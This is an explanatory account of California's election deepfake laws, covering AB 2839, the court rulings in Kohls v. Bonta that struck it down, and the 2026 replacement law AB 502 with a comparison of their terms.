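The Senate passed the bill on 29 August with 32 votes in favor. The bill's history records five votes against, while a later roll call lists six. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day by a vote of 63–8, above the two-thirds an urgency statute needs.

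Pellerin's office called the law "bipartisan", which was true of the votes. Three Assembly Republicans voted for the bill in May, and Republican Senator Scott Wilk supported it in August. But all 12 authors and coauthors were Democrats by July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). The early fact sheet had listed Lackey as a coauthor, but he did not vote on the bill in committee or on the floor in May.

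Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, along with AB 2655 and AB 2355, which required labels on political advertisements made or substantially altered with AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024). AB 2839 took effect that day, 49 days before the election.

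## The court defeat and the 2026 rewrite

AB 2839 was in full force for only 15 days. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued on 17 September 2024, the day Newsom signed the bill. He had made the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk shared, in which an imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that they filed within minutes of the signing. They also allege, without giving evidence, that legislators worked with Newsom's office to drop the bill's outright exemption for satire.

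The court decided the case under strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to laws limiting speech and one that few laws survive. A judge first asks whether the law singles out speech because of its content, as a ban on loudspeaker messages about elections would. A ban on all loudspeakers at night would not, because it treats a campaign speech and a pop song alike. If the law does single out speech, the state must prove that the law serves a "compelling" interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and that no less restrictive measure would work.

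On 2 October 2024, 34 days before the election, Judge John A. Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in Sacramento, issued a preliminary injunction blocking most of AB 2839 while the case continued. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Mendez accepted that California had a valid interest in protecting elections, but thought it could answer false speech with more speech. He wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". One of his examples, that the law might cover AI-generated estimates of turnout, was a stretch, because the law applied only to media that looked like an authentic record. He left in force only a rule on spoken labels for audio. The state did not appeal.

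### The August 2025 judgment

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, later joined the case. Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs on 29 August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by content because it applied only to speech about elections, and by viewpoint because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate or weakened confidence in a result but allowed fakes that flattered the same candidate. He also found that it discriminated by speaker because broadcasters and candidates who faked themselves could publish deceptive material with a disclaimer, while most other people could not.

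The state agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Its lawyers argued that AB 2839 resembled laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and that defamation law compensates people for harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". He cited *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court protected a man's lie about having won a military medal.

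Mendez thought the law departed most from defamation law by letting anyone who saw or heard a fake sue, even if the defendant had only republished it. In his view, this invited malicious lawsuits and let almost anyone become a "censorship czar".

California did persuade him that its interest was compelling. He cited the Biden robocall and research presented by the state's expert, which he said confirmed that political deepfakes can influence voters. The evidence was weaker than his conclusion suggests. In the parallel dispute over AB 2655, the state's expert acknowledged that the effects of deepfakes on confidence in elections "are understudied", according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). The group, a conservative legal organization, represents the Babylon Bee and had a strong reason to quote that concession.

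Mendez ruled against AB 2839 because he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on existing laws on defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. It could ban only lies that actually obstruct or intimidate voters, or limit the right to sue to candidates harmed by a fake. He also suggested a law against false statements about when, where or how to vote, though California already had one on polling places.

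The experts disagreed about whether corrections work. California's expert said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez held that California, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that these alternatives would fail.

The state argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' satire because it did not claim to be an authentic record. But people had mistaken some of the videos for real ones, and the state itself had argued in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris parody. Mendez concluded that satirists would feel compelled to add the label, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". On many videos, text of the required size would fill the screen.

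The state offered to give up the text-size rule to save the rest of the satire provision. Mendez refused because, without the main ban, the law would require labels on jokes but not on serious deception.

The judge also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt her with some voters and help her with others, so a speaker could not know in advance whether it was illegal. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody video that had started the case.

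The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, asked Mendez to save as much of the law as he could. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* argued that because nobody had yet enforced AB 2839, he should examine each possible use of it and remove only the faulty parts. EPIC compared faking an election official to impersonating a government officer, which is already illegal. It added that corrections work poorly when viewers cannot tell a fake from the truth, and that social media algorithms keep corrections from reaching the people who need them.

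Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time someone applies it, so its legitimate uses could not make it constitutional. He also noted EPIC's concession that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than impersonation laws.

EPIC's argument was strongest for the provisions on election officials and voting equipment. In 2024, Mendez had acknowledged that these might not yet affect Kohls, but he considered them suspect because their wording was similar to the rest of the law. The provisions closest to Pellerin's old job were therefore struck down in a case about parodies of politicians, and no court has tested them against an actual fake of a registrar or a voting machine.

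### What the judgment blocked

Mendez found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his final order protects fewer people than his 2024 preliminary order. It permanently bars Attorney General Rob Bonta, Secretary of State Shirley Weber and people working with them from enforcing the law "against the named Plaintiffs", a limit the preliminary order did not have. Mendez did not explain the change, but two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people outside a case. Section 20012 stayed in the Elections Code, and in principle a candidate could still have used it to sue someone other than the plaintiffs, though the defendant would have relied on Mendez's judgment.

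AB 2655, Marc Berman's companion law, required large platforms to remove or label fakes that users reported. In August 2025, Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He barred enforcement of AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. The state appealed on 19 September 2025, but the plaintiffs' reply lists only issues about AB 2655, so California seems to have accepted the judgment on AB 2839.

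There is no sign of a ruling in that appeal yet. The First Amendment Coalition, which had opposed AB 2839 in the Legislature, joined the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) in a brief against the state.

### Passing AB 502

Pellerin began rewriting her law before the final judgment. She and Berman introduced AB 502 on 10 February 2025, four months after the preliminary injunction. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy was again the sponsor, according to a September 2025 legislative analysis.

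The Assembly passed an early version 75–0 that April on its consent calendar, a list of bills that members approve without debate. LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) shows that senators amended the bill in June 2025 and again on 4 September, six days after the judgment, then set it aside. They revived and amended it in June 2026 and passed it 30–9 on 25 August. The Assembly accepted the changes 61–17 five days later. The unanimous vote came before the judgment and three rounds of Senate amendments, so it is poor evidence of support for the final law.

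Governor Newsom signed AB 502 on 19 September 2026, along with AB 282. He presented the whole package as protection from "Trump interference", although AB 502 applies equally to a Democrat who fakes a video of a Republican. AB 502 was an urgency statute, so it took effect in time for the November election.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), differs from the 2024 law in these ways:

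| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes of candidates and elected officials | 120 days before an election | 30 days before |
| Fakes of election officials and equipment | 120 days before to 60 days after | 30 days before to 38 days after |
| Test for candidates and elected officials | Likely to harm a candidate, or, for elected officials, to falsely undermine confidence in a result | Material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the process or outcome |
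| Test for election officials and equipment | Likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | Material to public confidence in the process or outcome |
| Satire and parody | Exempt only with a label | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognise it, or with a label |
| Label on a video | At least as large as any other text | At least 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is less |
| Who can sue | Anyone who saw or heard it, candidates, committees, election officials | The person depicted, candidates, committees, election officials |

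For the 3 November 2026 election, all the new periods opened on 4 October. The ban on fakes of candidates and elected officials ended on election day, while the ban on those of election officials and equipment runs until 11 December. Under the old law, the periods would have opened on 6 July, and the longer ones would have run until 2 January 2027. AB 502 cuts the longest period from 181 days to 69, counting election day.

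The new dates closely follow the election calendar. California counties must start mailing ballots 29 days before an election, so the ban begins just before people can vote. It ends on the state's deadline for certifying the results. The bill's findings instead justify the shorter period on the grounds that voters start to focus on elections in the final weeks, when a lie may go uncorrected until after they have voted.

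A shorter ban restricts less speech, but Mendez had not objected to the length of the old one. Kohls posted the Harris parody 102 days before the 2024 election, which would have been legal under AB 502's timetable, though reposting it in the last 30 days might not have been.

### How far AB 502 answers the court

The new materiality test responds to the finding of viewpoint discrimination. A fake that makes a candidate look heroic can now break the law if it would matter to voters, as can one that makes her look corrupt. But the test also widens the ban and takes it further from defamation, because a plaintiff no longer has to show even likely harm. AB 502 also leaves "material" undefined. A judge would still have to predict how voters would react, a requirement Mendez found too vague in the old law.

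The new wording may also cover more fakes about how to vote. The 2024 law could easily have missed a fake robocall in the governor's voice that gave the wrong polling place. AB 502 could cover such a call because of its effect on voters' decisions or confidence in the voting process. This kind of deception is closer to the harm Pellerin described in her story about the door hangers.

The exemption for obvious satire removes the label that Mendez said would ruin the joke. Its benefit is limited because the law already applied only to media that a reasonable person would believe was real. It should still help with videos like the Harris parody, which combined a realistic voice with absurd lines. Satire that could fool a reasonable person still needs a label, so someone could again claim that the state is compelling speech.

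The label is much less intrusive. On a landscape video 1,080 pixels high, the text must be about 43 pixels tall. Mailers, flyers and door hangers need 14-point type, and billboards and yard signs need lettering 5% as tall as the advertisement.

AB 502 may also have created a loophole. The old law exempted labelled content only if it was actually satire or parody, but the new one, read literally, exempts any fake that carries the satire label. Under that reading, someone could publish a realistic fake confession by a county registrar, label it "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" and avoid liability. A court might reject that interpretation.

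AB 502 allows the person depicted in a fake to seek court orders and damages. It also allows election officials and the candidates and committees in the election to do so, including rivals who do not appear in the fake. These groups could sue under AB 2839 too, but the official digest that precedes AB 502 gives the impression that only the person depicted can now sue. The bill removes the right of any viewer or listener to sue, which was the feature Mendez criticised most sharply, but it doesn't adopt his suggestion to limit lawsuits to candidates who suffered actual harm.

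AB 502 still treats speakers differently, keeping special rules for broadcasters, news publications and candidates who make fakes of themselves. It also still regulates speech because it concerns elections, so a court would apply strict scrutiny again. The state would have to show why measures such as public education were not enough. A challenger could cite the small sum for countering misinformation in the 2026 budget as evidence that the state had barely tried a less restrictive alternative.

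AB 502 is easier to defend than AB 2839, especially when a fake shows an election official or voting equipment during the count. Its rules on candidates are harder to defend because they restrict campaign speech in the last month before an election, when the First Amendment protects it most strongly, and because they depend on an undefined test.

### Opposition and first use

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition opposed AB 502, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law partly addresses the Coalition's earlier complaint about who could sue, since ordinary viewers no longer can. It does less to address the Foundation's objections, because people who republish a fake with malice are still liable.

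*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) objects more broadly to the election deepfake laws that 31 states have passed. It argues that a narrow definition of the technology lets liars evade the law by switching tools, while a broad one catches ordinary editing. AB 502 partly avoids the second problem by keeping the old exclusion for minor edits. But it still covers only digital fakes, so it would not apply to an unaltered video of an actor posing as a registrar.

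The same article describes a case much closer to Pellerin's concerns than the Harris parody. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during the June 2026 primary, people had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. AB 502 could apply to such a video if it showed ballots or equipment in a materially false way. The registrar could sue even if he didn't appear in the video, but he would still have to find the person responsible and prove malice.

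Nobody appears to have sued under AB 502, or challenged it in court, in the 11 weeks after Newsom signed it.
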